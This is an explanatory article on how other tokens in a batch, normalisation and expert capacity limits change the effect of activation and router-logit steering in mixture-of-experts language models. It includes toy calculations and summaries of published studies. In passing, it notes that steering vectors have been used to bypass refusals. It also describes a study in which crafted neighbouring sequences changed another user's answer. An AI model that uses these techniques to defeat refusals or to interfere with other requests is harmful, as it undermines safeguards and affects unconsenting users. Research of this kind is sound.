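# How other tokens in the batch change the effect of steering in mixture-of-experts models

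## How tokens reach experts, and what steering changes

A mixture-of-experts model is a language model in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs by altering numbers inside it, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Language models usually process many texts at once, and in some mixture-of-experts designs, which sub-networks process one text depends partly on the contents of the others. In those designs, steering can work in one run and fail in another on the same prompt, and it can change the output for a text that nobody steered.

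### The layer and its router

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens of the same text, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the hidden state, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

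A mixture-of-experts layer has many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of the single one. *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of what routers specialise in, gives the standard form. The router is a small linear map with one row of weights, w_e, for each expert e. Multiplying the hidden state h by these rows produces one raw score per expert, the router logit:

r = W h, or for a single expert, r_e = w_e·h

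A softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values, runs only those, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight g_e:

y = Σ g_e E_e(h), summed over the k selected experts

Top-k selection of this kind goes back to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which used it to save computation. Current models select a small fraction of their experts for each token. According to *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B uses 4 of 128 experts per layer, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 8 of 256, plus one shared expert that every token passes through regardless of its scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

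Some models compute the weights with a sigmoid on each logit instead of a softmax across them, and some rescale the selected weights to sum to 1 (*Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026). These choices change how much each selected expert contributes, but not which experts the router selects for a token, because both functions preserve the order of that token's logits.

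For example, suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2, and a token's hidden state is h = (2, 1). If the router rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the logits are 2, 1, −2 and 1.5. The token therefore goes to experts 1 and 4, and experts 2 and 3 do not process it. A softmax over all four logits gives experts 1 and 4 weights of 0.50 and 0.30, which become 0.62 and 0.38 if rescaled to sum to 1.

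### Two kinds of steering

Hidden-state steering adds a vector v to a token's internal representation. In the usual method, which *MASCing* (2026) describes, researchers run the model on inputs that show a trait and inputs that do not, then add the difference between the resulting internal states to the residual stream. They have used these vectors to bypass refusals and shape personality traits, among other uses. The method comes from dense models, where the vector changes only the input to later layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has a router, the vector can also change which experts process the token.

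How much it does so follows directly from the router equation. If v enters exactly at the router's input, the new logit of expert e is w_e·(h + v) = r_e + w_e·v. Every token that receives v gets the same shift of w_e·v. With v = (−0.5, 1) in the toy case:

| Expert | Logit before | Shift w_e·v | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | +0.25 | 1.75 |

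The token now goes to experts 2 and 4, and expert 1 drops out. In general, expert a overtakes expert b when (w_a − w_b)·v exceeds the lead r_b − r_a that b had before steering. Here that product is 1.5 and the lead was 1. For a second token with hidden state (4, 1), expert 1 leads expert 2 by 3, so the same vector does not change its experts. Steering therefore changes the choice of experts in jumps, and a slightly stronger vector may leave the selection unchanged or replace one expert with another. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* acknowledged that top-k gating creates "theoretically scary discontinuities", but reported no practical problems from them in its experiments.

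A steering vector can also leave the router's logits unchanged. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden state into a part that determines the logits and a part orthogonal to all the router's rows, which cannot affect them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the orthogonal part is large because hidden states have 2,048 numbers and each layer's router has only 128 rows, one per expert. A random vector would therefore lie mostly in that part. But researchers build steering vectors from hidden states, and Ye and colleagues found that routers put their largest weights on the coordinates where hidden states are already largest (a correlation of about 0.6 across six models). A steering vector therefore has a fair chance of overlapping with the directions that affect routing.

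The same steering vector can have a much larger or smaller effect depending on which experts receive the steered token. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied four steering methods to Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, and found an average success rate of 9.5%. The rate rose to 51.8% when they made the steered model keep the expert choices of the unsteered run. The comparison covers only one model, and the steering vectors themselves caused the routing changes. The result is still a reason to study other causes of a change in experts.

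*RARE* removes from v the component that affects the router, so that W v = 0 and the logits at the edited layer don't change. Routing at later layers can still change, because the altered state passes through experts and attention, which can move part of the change into directions that affect the next router. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the state that doesn't affect one layer's router predicted the next layer's top expert with roughly 65–75% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the model once without steering, store the router inputs, and correct the drift at chosen later layers.

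Router-logit steering changes the router's scores directly instead of changing the hidden state. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) first look for experts that a model uses more often under one behaviour than under its opposite, such as safe versus unsafe answers. They then apply a log-softmax to put the scores from all layers on one scale. To promote an expert, they set its score just above the highest in the layer, for instance by 0.01. To suppress it, they set its score just below the lowest. The model then selects its top k experts as usual. In the toy case, promoting expert 3 would move it from last place to first, with a weight of about 0.50, and expert 1 would keep the other half.

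Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, instead add a constant, usually 8, to the logit of one target expert in each steered layer. This is a much stronger intervention. Adding 8 to expert 3 in the toy case gives it a weight of 0.98. They measured a similar effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the expert that naturally ranks first has a weight of about 0.42 and the bias raised the target's weight to about 0.96. The intervention therefore changes both which experts are selected and how much each contributes. When they steered a colon in Python code to the experts that normally handle the colon in clock times, the share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%. As they point out, the method's advantage is that each expert still receives the same input, so a changed output comes from the choice and weighting of experts.

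With both kinds of steering, the result at a given layer therefore depends on which k experts end up running.

### Normalisation makes the shift uneven

The shift is w_e·v only if the vector is added directly to the router's input. Researchers more often add it to the residual stream, which is usually normalised before it reaches the router. MaxText's code for Mixtral adds the attention output to the stream and normalises the sum before the feed-forward part, and EasyDeL's *modeling qwen3 moe* documents the same arrangement for Qwen3. Qwen3 uses RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced to make a network insensitive to the overall scale of its inputs. RMSNorm divides the state x by its root mean square, RMS(x), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant (*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, 2026).

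Let u_e stand for the router row w_e with those learned constants multiplied in. Some algebra then gives the change in the logit of expert e when v enters before the normalisation:

shift = u_e·v / RMS(x + v) + r_e × (RMS(x) / RMS(x + v) − 1)

The first term is the earlier shift, now divided by the size of the steered state, so it is smaller for tokens with large hidden states. The second term rescales the token's original logit. Both terms depend on x, so the total shift differs from token to token.

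In the toy router, with all learned constants equal to 1, two tokens with states (2, 1) and (4, 2) become identical after normalisation because they point in the same direction. Both have logits of 1.26, 0.63, −1.26 and 0.95, so both go to experts 1 and 4. Adding the same v = (−0.5, 1) to each before normalisation raises the logit of expert 2 by 0.50 for the smaller token but by only 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller token moves to experts 2 and 4 while the larger stays with 1 and 4, a difference that nobody could have predicted from the router's original scores alone.

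If v is orthogonal to every router row, so that u_e·v = 0 for all experts, the first term vanishes. Adding v still changes the size of the state, so the second term multiplies all of the token's logits by a common factor. This keeps the order of the token's experts the same but changes the level of its scores, which matters in any design that ranks one token's scores against another's.

### Batches

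Graphics processors run a model efficiently when they apply the same weights to many tokens at once. A serving system therefore gathers tokens from several requests into a batch and sends them through the model in one forward pass. The Mixtral code in vLLM, a program for serving language models, flattens the hidden states into one list and multiplies it by the router weights to produce a table of logits with a row for each token and a column for each expert.

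The number of tokens a request adds to the batch depends on its stage. While the model reads the prompt, all the prompt's tokens are available at once, so a 1,000-token prompt can put 1,000 rows into one forward pass, though many servers split long prompts into chunks. During ordinary decoding, each new token depends on the one before it, so every sequence adds one token per pass. With 128 experts and k = 8, a batch of 32 decoding conversations has 32 tokens and produces 256 selections, or two per expert on average, so one token more or less at an expert noticeably changes its load. If a server mixes the two stages and a new 1,000-token prompt joins 31 decoding conversations, 97% of the tokens in that pass come from a single request.

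Users have little control over which prompts share a batch with theirs. Servers commonly add waiting requests and remove finished ones between forward passes, depending on arrival times, lengths and free memory, and someone who calls a model over the internet can't see this happen. A researcher with a private machine can set the batch size, but evaluation code often fills the batch with whatever prompts come next in the dataset. Steering can also change the grouping. If steered answers are shorter, their sequences finish earlier and other prompts take their places. The same prompt may then share its batch with different prompts in the steered and unsteered runs, even though the researcher gave both runs the same prompts in the same order.

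### When the neighbours matter

In many models, other requests in the batch don't affect which experts a token goes to. In token choice, each token goes to its own highest-scoring experts. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as routing every token independently. If the routing is also dropless, meaning that no expert has a limit on how many tokens it can take and the model carries out every assignment, and if the arithmetic is exact, then a token's experts at a layer depend only on its hidden state h there. The router computes the token's logits from h alone and selects experts using only those logits. Attention brings information from earlier tokens of the same text into h, but nothing from other requests. The same argument applies at each layer in turn, so the result holds for the whole model.

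A layer is batch-dependent if this condition fails, that is, if a token with the same hidden state can reach different experts in different batches. When the condition holds, a given change to a token's hidden state or logits has the same effect on its routing in every batch, and steering one request cannot affect another. (Later tokens in the steered text do change, as they would in a dense model.) Neither is guaranteed in a batch-dependent layer. Batch dependence has three quite different sources.

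Rounding is the least dramatic of these effects, and it occurs in dropless models too. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. A different batch size can change that order, and two nearly tied logits may then swap places.

Whether tokens are compared with each other depends on the routing design. In expert choice, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch up to a fixed number, and Sun and colleagues note that a token's selection therefore depends on the scores of all the others. The size of a token's scores matters here, as well as their order. A steering vector orthogonal to every router row could never change a selection under token choice, but under expert choice it might still prevent a token from being selected by shrinking its logits relative to those of other tokens.

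Capacity limits can break the guarantee even when each token chooses its own experts. Many systems have set a capacity, the largest number of tokens an expert may process in one forward pass. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) describes overflow at popular experts as a regular by-product of sparse routing. A token's requested experts, the ones its scores select, may therefore differ from its admitted experts, the ones that process it. Steering controls which experts a token requests. If a requested expert is full, the steered token may be turned away, or it may be admitted and displace a token from someone else's text. Such displacement is a form of spillover, a change in how an unsteered token is processed that is caused by steering another token in the batch.

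## Token choice with a limit on each expert

The limit on how many tokens an expert may process began as an engineering measure. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes a language model built for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, whose software requires the size of every array to be fixed before the program runs. The router assigns tokens to experts while the program is running, so the number each expert will receive is not known in advance. The model therefore gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens. If fewer tokens arrive, the program pads the empty places, which wastes computation but doesn't affect the result. If more arrive, the expert doesn't process the extra tokens.

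*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which describes a translation model with 600 billion parameters trained on 2,048 TPUs, gives a further reason for the limit. It notes that a router without constraints tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the busy experts slow down training and the others learn little. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2021) uses the same approach in V-MoE, an image model whose tokens are patches of a picture. All three systems also add a term to the training objective that rewards an even load, but that term only influences the router's average behaviour, whereas the capacity limit applies in every forward pass.

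### How large the limit is

In the form that Riquelme and colleagues use, the limit for each expert is

capacity = round(k × C × tokens in the batch / number of experts)

In the formula, k is the number of experts each token requests, and C, the capacity factor, is the ratio of each expert's limit to an even share of the load. V-MoE has 32 experts per layer and uses k = 2 and C = 1.05 in its main training runs, so each expert can take up to 5% more than an even share.

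Fedus and colleagues used k = 1 and compared capacity factors of 1.0, 1.25 and 2.0 in a model with 128 experts. Lowering the capacity factor from 2.0 to 1.0 raised training speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second and reduced negative log perplexity, a measure of prediction quality where higher is better, from −1.554 to −1.561. The tighter limit therefore made predictions only slightly worse on average, but the average does not show which tokens were affected.

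The "batch" in the formula may be smaller than the set of tokens in the forward pass. Lepikhin and colleagues split the tokens into groups and give each group its own share of every expert's places. The published code for Switch Transformer counts tokens separately on each processor core. Tokens compete for places only within their group or core, so changing the number of cores can change the routing of the same requests.

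### Admission in batch order

All three systems start from the same procedure:

1. The router scores each token and ranks its k requested experts.
2. The program goes through the tokens in batch order and gives each one a place at its first-choice expert, if that expert still has one.
3. Once every first choice has had its turn, the program goes through the tokens again for their second choices, using whatever places remain. It repeats this for larger k.
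4. A request that finds no place lapses, but the token keeps any other places it has won. If all its requests lapse, its hidden state passes through the layer unchanged, along the residual connection.

Because of this order, the effect of steering depends on both whether an expert enters a token's top k and how high it ranks there. If steering makes an expert the token's first choice, that request is handled before every second choice in the batch, while a request for an expert raised only to second place is handled after all the first choices. The method of Fayyaz and colleagues sets the promoted expert's score just above the highest in the layer, so it always makes that expert the first choice.

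In the first round, a steered token can displace only tokens that come after it in the batch. But its first-choice request can also take a place that an earlier token would have got in the second round. When the model reads a prompt in a single pass, steering a late token could therefore change how the model processes an earlier token in the same text. The attention step in a language model normally prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones.

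Spillover can also give an unsteered token an expert it would otherwise have lost. When a steered token switches experts, it frees a place at its old one. If that expert was full, the next token in line takes that place.

Fedus and colleagues also tried rerouting overflow tokens instead of dropping them. If a token's expert is full, their variant, No-Token-Left-Behind, sends the token to the expert with the next-highest score, and it can repeat this until almost every token has a place. They expected better and more stable training but found no benefit. They suggested this was because the network learns to associate particular tokens with particular experts, and rerouting breaks those associations.

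Dropping and rerouting can make a steering experiment fail in different ways. Suppose a researcher promotes an expert by raising its router logit and changes nothing else. If the promoted expert is full, rerouting usually sends the token to the expert it would have used without steering, so the intervention seems to have had no effect on that token. Under dropping, the token gets no expert, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the promoted expert.

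### Admission by gate weight

With batch order, a token's chance of getting a place depends on its arbitrary position in the batch. Riquelme and colleagues proposed Batch Prioritized Routing, which first sorts the batch's tokens by their largest gate weight and then follows the same rounds. They wanted to reduce the capacity and drop the least useful patches, such as plain background. With low capacity, this worked far better than batch order, and V-MoE stayed competitive with a dense model while processing only 15–30% of the tokens. They acknowledged that the gate weight mainly reflects how well a token and an expert match, so it is only a rough guide to the token's importance.

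Under this rule, steering that raises a token's largest gate weight also causes the token to be assigned earlier. An example in the paper's appendix has two patches, the first with weights of 0.7 and 0.2 for its two experts and the second with 0.5 and 0.4. The first patch is assigned before the second in both rounds, even though its second-choice weight is smaller. If steering raises the second patch's largest weight from 0.5 to 0.8, the second patch is assigned first in both rounds instead. If both patches have the same second choice and that expert has only one place left, the unsteered patch then loses the place, even though the steering did not target that expert.

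Steering can also lower a token's priority. Because of the normalisation, a vector orthogonal to all the router's rows can still multiply a token's logits by a common factor. In the toy router, the normalised logits of 1.26, 0.63, −1.26 and 0.95 give a largest weight of 0.43. Multiplying the logits by 0.8 reduces that weight to 0.40. The router still selects the same experts for the token, but any token with a weight between those two values now goes ahead of it.

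### Steering part of a batch

In a batch of 1,024 tokens with 8 experts, k = 1 and C = 1.25, an even share is 128 tokens, so each expert has 160 places. Suppose steering makes every steered token request the same target expert, and the unsteered tokens spread evenly over all eight.

If s tokens are steered, the target receives s + (1,024 − s)/8 requests. This reaches 160 when s is about 37, or 3.6% of the batch. Beyond that point, additional steering only adds to the overflow:

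| Tokens steered | Requests to the target | Share of requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 100% |
| 37 | about 160 | nearly 100% |
| 256 | 352 | 45% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 15.6% |

The target processes 160 tokens in each of the last two rows, so extending the intervention from a quarter of the batch to all of it doesn't increase that number.

When a quarter of the batch is steered, 96 unsteered tokens also have the target expert as their top choice, and the success rate of steering depends on the order in which tokens are given places. If the steered tokens come first, 160 of the 256 get a place (62.5%) and all 96 unsteered tokens lose their only expert. If the steered tokens come last, only 64 get a place (25%) and no unsteered token loses its place. If the two kinds are evenly mixed, about 116 steered tokens get a place and about 52 unsteered tokens lose theirs. Batch Prioritized Routing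 would place the steered tokens first if steering gave them the highest weights in the batch.

Counting places separately on each core can make the overflow much worse. Suppose the 1,024 tokens are split evenly over eight cores, so that each core has 128 tokens and 20 places per expert. If the 37 steered tokens all belong to one text on one core, they and the core's other tokens make about 48 requests for one expert's 20 places, and only 41% succeed. Almost all of these requests would have fitted if the batch had not been divided.

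More generally, if a fraction f of the tokens is steered and there are E experts, the admitted share is C / (1 + f(E/k − 1)), capped at 100%. The ratio E/k is large in current models. With 128 experts, k = 8 and C = 1.25, steering 1.7% of the tokens would fill the target, and if all of them were steered, only 7.8% would be admitted. These figures assume that the unsteered tokens are spread evenly across the experts. A target that is already popular fills sooner.

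The measured average then mixes two effects. With every token steered in the example, it is 15.6% the effect of the target expert and 84.4% the effect of having no expert at that layer. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of outputs without steering, in 80% when the target processes the token and in 20% when the token loses its expert. The experiment would report 29% and make a strong intervention look weak. Now suppose instead that the target has no effect, but losing an expert raises the rate to 40%. The experiment would report 37%, and a researcher who recorded only the requested experts would credit the target with a change caused by overflow. (The percentages are invented, and real outputs depend on many tokens and layers at once.)

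### Losing one expert or all of them

In the example above, a token that loses its place has no expert at that layer. With k = 2, it may still have its other expert. Lepikhin and colleagues count a token as overflowed only when both of its experts are full.

With k = 2 and everything else unchanged, each expert has 320 places. If steering makes the target every token's first choice, 320 tokens get it. The other 704 (69%) get only their second choice, which has room because the second choices are spread over seven experts at about 146 each. If steering instead makes every token choose the same two experts in the same order, the first 320 tokens in the batch get both and the other 704 get neither. Riquelme and colleagues point out in a footnote that one token may get all its choices while another, whose requested experts are popular, gets none.

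The effect of a partial loss depends on the gate weights. GShard rescales the two weights to sum to 1 before it checks for free places. If the toy token, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38, lost its second expert, the first would stay at 0.62 and the layer's output would lack the second expert's contribution. A program that rescales after the check would raise the remaining weight to 1. For that case, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the change in the layer's output in *CIPHER-MoE*. If r is the fraction of the gate weight that survives and V is the largest size of an expert's output, the layer's output moves by at most 2V(1 − r), which is 0.76V here. Without the later rescaling, the same reasoning gives V(1 − r), or 0.38V. These are upper limits for one layer, and the actual change may be much smaller.

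Losing an expert with a small weight has little effect on a token, but strong router-logit steering puts most of the weight on the target expert. The bias used by Athmaram and colleagues gave the target expert a weight of about 0.96, so a token that lost that expert would keep only about 4% of its gate weight.

GShard (Lepikhin et al.) makes this worse because, to save capacity, it uses a token's second expert only with a probability of twice that expert's rescaled weight. In the toy router, adding 8 to the logit of expert 3 leaves the second expert with a weight of about 0.02, so it runs about 4% of the time. If expert 3 is full, the token gets no expert in about 96% of cases, although k is nominally 2. Results also vary between runs on an identical batch, so repeating the experiment would require the same random numbers.

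In a model with a shared expert, such as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a token that lost all its routed experts would still pass through the shared one, so it would lose less.

### How often tokens lose their places

A capacity limit gives the same result whenever the whole batch is the same, except where routing uses random draws, as in GShard. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when a group contains tokens from different inputs, the tokens compete for places, so the output for one text depends on the whole batch. The same prompt can therefore give different outputs in different batches. Keeping each group within a single text would prevent this, but they note that larger groups usually perform better because they give the router more freedom.

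The same work measured how often tokens in image models were not processed by any expert. With k = 1 and C = 1, this happened to about 15% of tokens in models with 16 to 32 experts. With 100 to 1,000 experts, the figure for token choice reached about 25% in some cases. Fedus and colleagues had reported much lower rates for Switch Transformer, typically under 1%, when training included a strong enough incentive to balance the load across experts. The models, data and amounts of spare expert capacity differ, so neither figure can be taken as typical of capacity limits in general.

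Group size probably explains part of the gap. Even a perfectly balanced router sends some experts more tokens than others by chance, and this matters more when each expert receives only a few on average. In the batch of 1,024 tokens and 8 experts, the limit of 160 is three standard deviations above the mean of 128, so chance alone rarely fills an expert. In the earlier decoding batch of 32 tokens, with 128 experts and k = 8, the mean is only two tokens per expert. With C = 1.25 the formula gives 2.5 places, which must be rounded to 2 or 3. If tokens were assigned to experts at random, about 26% of requests would fail with two places and about 10% with three. These failures would occur even without steering, and one steered token can be enough to fill an expert.

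The content of the batch also matters. *OpenMoE* (2024), a study of a family of open language models with 32 experts per layer, found that the router assigns most tokens to experts based on the token itself, almost regardless of context. It tended strongly to send newlines, equals signs and the word "and", all of which are common in code and mathematics, to one expert. In a model like this, a steered token routed to that expert would be less likely to get a place if the rest of the batch came from computer programs than if it came from novels.

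### Tokens late in a text

When a model processes a whole text in one pass and admits tokens in order, the early tokens fill the experts, which then drop later ones. *OpenMoE* calls this Drop-towards-the-End. On the kinds of text used in pre-training, the experts dropped few tokens, even beyond position 1,500. On multilingual text and on instructions with answers, they dropped a large share of the later tokens. *OpenMoE* attributes this to the router's preferences, which become fixed very early in training, when the router learns to balance the load on the pre-training data, and never adapt to other text. Fine-tuning on instructions made no significant difference.

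The study also suggests that token dropping is "probably" why its chat model did worse on the second turn of a conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores chat models out of ten, the model fell from 4.69 on the first turn to 3.26 on the second. But TinyLLaMA, a dense model that has no experts and so cannot drop tokens this way, fell slightly further, from 4.08 to 2.54. The measured dropping rates are therefore much better evidence for the problem than the chat scores.

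Researchers usually test steering on instructions and answers, where the most important tokens often come late. The model predicts the first word of an answer at the last token of the prompt. Suppose the 1,024 tokens in the earlier example are a single prompt, and a researcher steers all of them to the target expert. Only the first 160 reach it, so steering can affect the first word of the answer only indirectly, through what the last token receives from earlier tokens by attention. Steering only the last token would avoid that overflow, but the expert might already be full of tokens routed there without steering. Comparing early and late steering in such a model would not separate the effect of position from the effect of the limit.

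During ordinary decoding, if the program counts only the tokens in the current pass, the earlier tokens of a text no longer take up places. A token's chance of getting a place with an expert then depends on where its text sits in the batch. A text near the end may lose places throughout its answer that it would have kept at the front.

### Capacity limits in 2026

Some well-known models, such as Mixtral, have no capacity limit, but engineers still use limits to train the largest models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models of 284 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters on specialised data, such as medical questions and operations research. In the smallest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10% of the experts received more than 88% of the load on such data. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran out of memory before its first training step with ordinary routing.

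The method leaves each token's top-k requests unchanged and caps each expert at eight times an even share. Although this limit is loose, it lowered the peak share of tokens going to a single expert from as much as 83.6% to 18.7%. That is almost exactly the cap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 256 experts and k = 6, since 8 × 6 / 256 is 18.75%. If a steering method sent every token to one expert, the same limit would block more than 80% of those requests.

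Li and colleagues compared dropping the excess requests with rerouting them to other suitable experts. Across three models and three kinds of task, dropping scored higher in five of the nine comparisons and rerouting in four. Most of the differences were about a point or less, and the largest, three points on questions about social situations, favoured rerouting. Li and colleagues report that rerouting gave worse results, though these scores don't clearly show that. They suggest that the extra tokens interfere with what the receiving experts have learned, an explanation similar to one Fedus and colleagues offered five years earlier. Dropping was consistently faster, with training speeds of 1.13 to 1.94 times those of ordinary routing, against 1.10 to 1.68 for rerouting.

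The method also admits tokens in a different order. When an expert has too many requests, it keeps the tokens whose hidden states have the highest cosine similarity to its router row. This is a problem for steering vectors that leave the logits unchanged, such as those of *RARE*. Suppose a vector is orthogonal to every router row and to the token's hidden state, and half as long as that state. Adding it leaves the logits the same, but makes the state 12% longer and shrinks its cosine similarity to every router row by 11%. The token still requests the same experts, but one with too many requests may no longer keep it.

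These results all come from training. If an operator removes the limit when serving the fine-tuned model, its routing no longer depends on free places, and the calculations above do not apply. An operator can also impose a limit on a model that was trained without one, as *OpenMoE* did with Mixtral.

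## What happened when capacity limits were added to trained models

Two studies added a capacity limit to models that normally run without one. The weights stayed the same, so any change in the output came from the limit. One study tested whether other text in a batch could change a model's answer, and the other was meant to make models run faster. Both measured routing and answers, but neither steered a model, so any effect on steering has to be inferred from their results.

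### The same prompt with different neighbours

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, put a 12-token arithmetic prompt in a batch of eight sequences and ran it through Mixtral-8x7B with a limit of 38 tokens per expert. When they changed only the other sequences, the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

The limit of 38 tokens per expert was not especially tight. The batch had 96 tokens, which made 192 requests at k = 2, or an average of 24 per expert, so the capacity factor C was about 1.6. The eight experts had 304 places in total, so a token could lose a place only if too many requests went to the same expert. If a program admits tokens in batch order and the prompt comes last, 38 of the other 84 tokens can fill an expert, leaving no room for the prompt's tokens.

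Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with other limits. The answer changed at C = 0.8 and C = 1.6, but not at 2 or above. At C = 0.8 the experts have 19 places each, or 152 in total, so at least 40 of the 192 requests fail whatever the batch contains. At C = 2 an expert has 48 places and overflows only if more than half the batch's tokens request it. Overflow becomes impossible only at C = 4, when each expert has a place for every token. So even at C = 2, the prompt may have lost some of its experts without changing its most likely answer.

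They also tested the prompt at the front of the batch. There, its tokens always get their first-choice experts, because tokens are admitted in batch order and the prompt's 12 tokens cannot fill an expert's 38 places. Their second choices are not guaranteed if the program assigns all first choices before any second choices, as V-MoE does, because other tokens in the batch can fill those experts first.

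This is good evidence that an answer can depend on the rest of the batch, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens. Hayes and colleagues used one main prompt, chose the other inputs in the batch to cause the change, and describe their experiment as a "toy experimental setting". Mixtral's default routing has no capacity limit and was unaffected.

A researcher might also count a switch from "2" to "1" as successful steering. If the steered and unsteered runs had different neighbours, the researcher could not tell whether the steering or the neighbours caused the switch. Steering could also fill an expert more directly than choosing text does. In this batch, steering four of the seven neighbours to the same expert would produce 48 requests for its 38 places.

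### Limits added for speed

Large models often spread their experts over several processors, and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert does. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, call this delay the Straggler Effect. In one layer of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, they found an expert with more than seven times the average load. The busiest experts in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE, which their developers built from dense models, had less than three times the average load.

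He and colleagues reduced these peaks by limiting each expert's capacity at inference. They use the same capacity formula as the training systems but round the result down, and they count tokens separately on each device. In a small decoding batch, the limit can round down to zero. For example, with 128 experts, k = 8 and C = 1.5, a batch of eight tokens gives each expert a capacity of 0.75 tokens. Unless the program sets a minimum, no routed expert would process any tokens.

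The experiments compared four rules for choosing which tokens to drop from an expert that is over capacity. Order keeps the earliest tokens in the batch, Reverse Order keeps the latest, and Random keeps a random selection. Score keeps the tokens with the highest gate weights for that expert, whereas Batch Prioritized Routing ranks each token by its largest gate weight across all experts.

The table shows OLMoE's average accuracy on eight benchmarks of commonsense, reading and factual knowledge. Without a capacity limit, the average was 64.0%.

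| Rule | C = 2.0 | C = 1.5 | C = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Reverse Order | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Random | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Score | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

At C = 2.0, the Score rule did not reduce average accuracy, while the other rules reduced it by about three points. The gap widened as the limit tightened. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, accuracy at C = 1.0 was 47.8% with Score and 36.9% with Order, compared with 52.5% without a limit. Order and Reverse Order did about equally badly, which suggests that the gate weight of a lost assignment affects accuracy more than the token's position does.

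Accuracy sometimes rose as the limit tightened. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, Order scored 76.6% at C = 2.0, 54.0% at C = 1.5 and 58.0% at C = 1.0. A tighter limit could have this effect by changing which tokens compete at later layers, but the results don't identify the cause.

He and colleagues then tested the score-based rule, which they call Token Drop, on four models trained to follow instructions. They added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to the benchmarks. They also tested Expanded Drop, which lets tokens use spare capacity in other experts on the same device.

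| Model | C | No limit | Token Drop | Expanded Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-Instruct | 2.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-Chat | 1.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 2.0 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 74.5 |

Token Drop lowered average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points, and Expanded Drop recovered most or all of that loss. Mixtral ran 1.87 times as fast with Token Drop and 1.85 times as fast with Expanded Drop. This is a reasonable trade for an operator who cares about average accuracy.

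### When the target expert is already full

A dropping rule affects a steered token only if one of the experts chosen for it is full. *RankLane* (Ni, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how uneven the load can be without steering by running Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight kinds of text, including mathematics problems, code, news articles and Chinese sentence pairs. In at least one layer, an expert received 127 of the 128 tokens in a chunk of text. With C = 1.5, that expert would have 12 places and would drop 115 of them. Under Order, steering another token towards that expert would probably have no effect if the token came late in the chunk.

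The busiest experts also changed with the kind of text. Ni and colleagues compared the 16 busiest experts in each layer using the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The index ranged from 0.52 to 0.88 for two halves of the same workload, but only from 0.00 to 0.33 for different workloads. So the kind of text in the batch affects whether a target expert has room.

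Their own system runs on chips that need fixed capacities, but it avoids the problem by processing the whole chunk again, with enough room for every token, if any expert overflows. Each token then goes to all the experts the router chose for it. A fixed capacity at inference therefore makes routing depend on the batch only if the program drops or reroutes the excess tokens.

### What each rule would do to a steered token

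He and colleagues did not test steering, so the effects described here are inferences from their rules and pseudo-code.

Under Order, steered tokens late in a text would have the disadvantage that *OpenMoE* measured. Reverse Order would favour them instead, so a steered token could take places in an expert directly from earlier tokens in the same text, if the model processes them in the same pass.

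Under Random, every token routed to a full expert is equally likely to get a place. Results could therefore vary between runs on an identical batch, as in GShard. Failures to get a place also accumulate over layers. If a steered token gets a place at its target expert 90% of the time at each layer, independently, a token steered at 16 layers reaches its target at all of them only 18.5% of the time.

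Under Score, the outcome depends on how strongly the intervention raises the target's gate weight. In the four-expert toy router, raising expert 3's logit just above the highest one, as Fayyaz et al.'s method does, gives it a weight of 0.34. If that expert has two places, the steered token gets one when two neighbours routed to it have weights of 0.30 and 0.25, but not when their weights are 0.45 and 0.40. He et al. call this rule stable because shuffling the batch doesn't affect the outcome, but changing the neighbours can.

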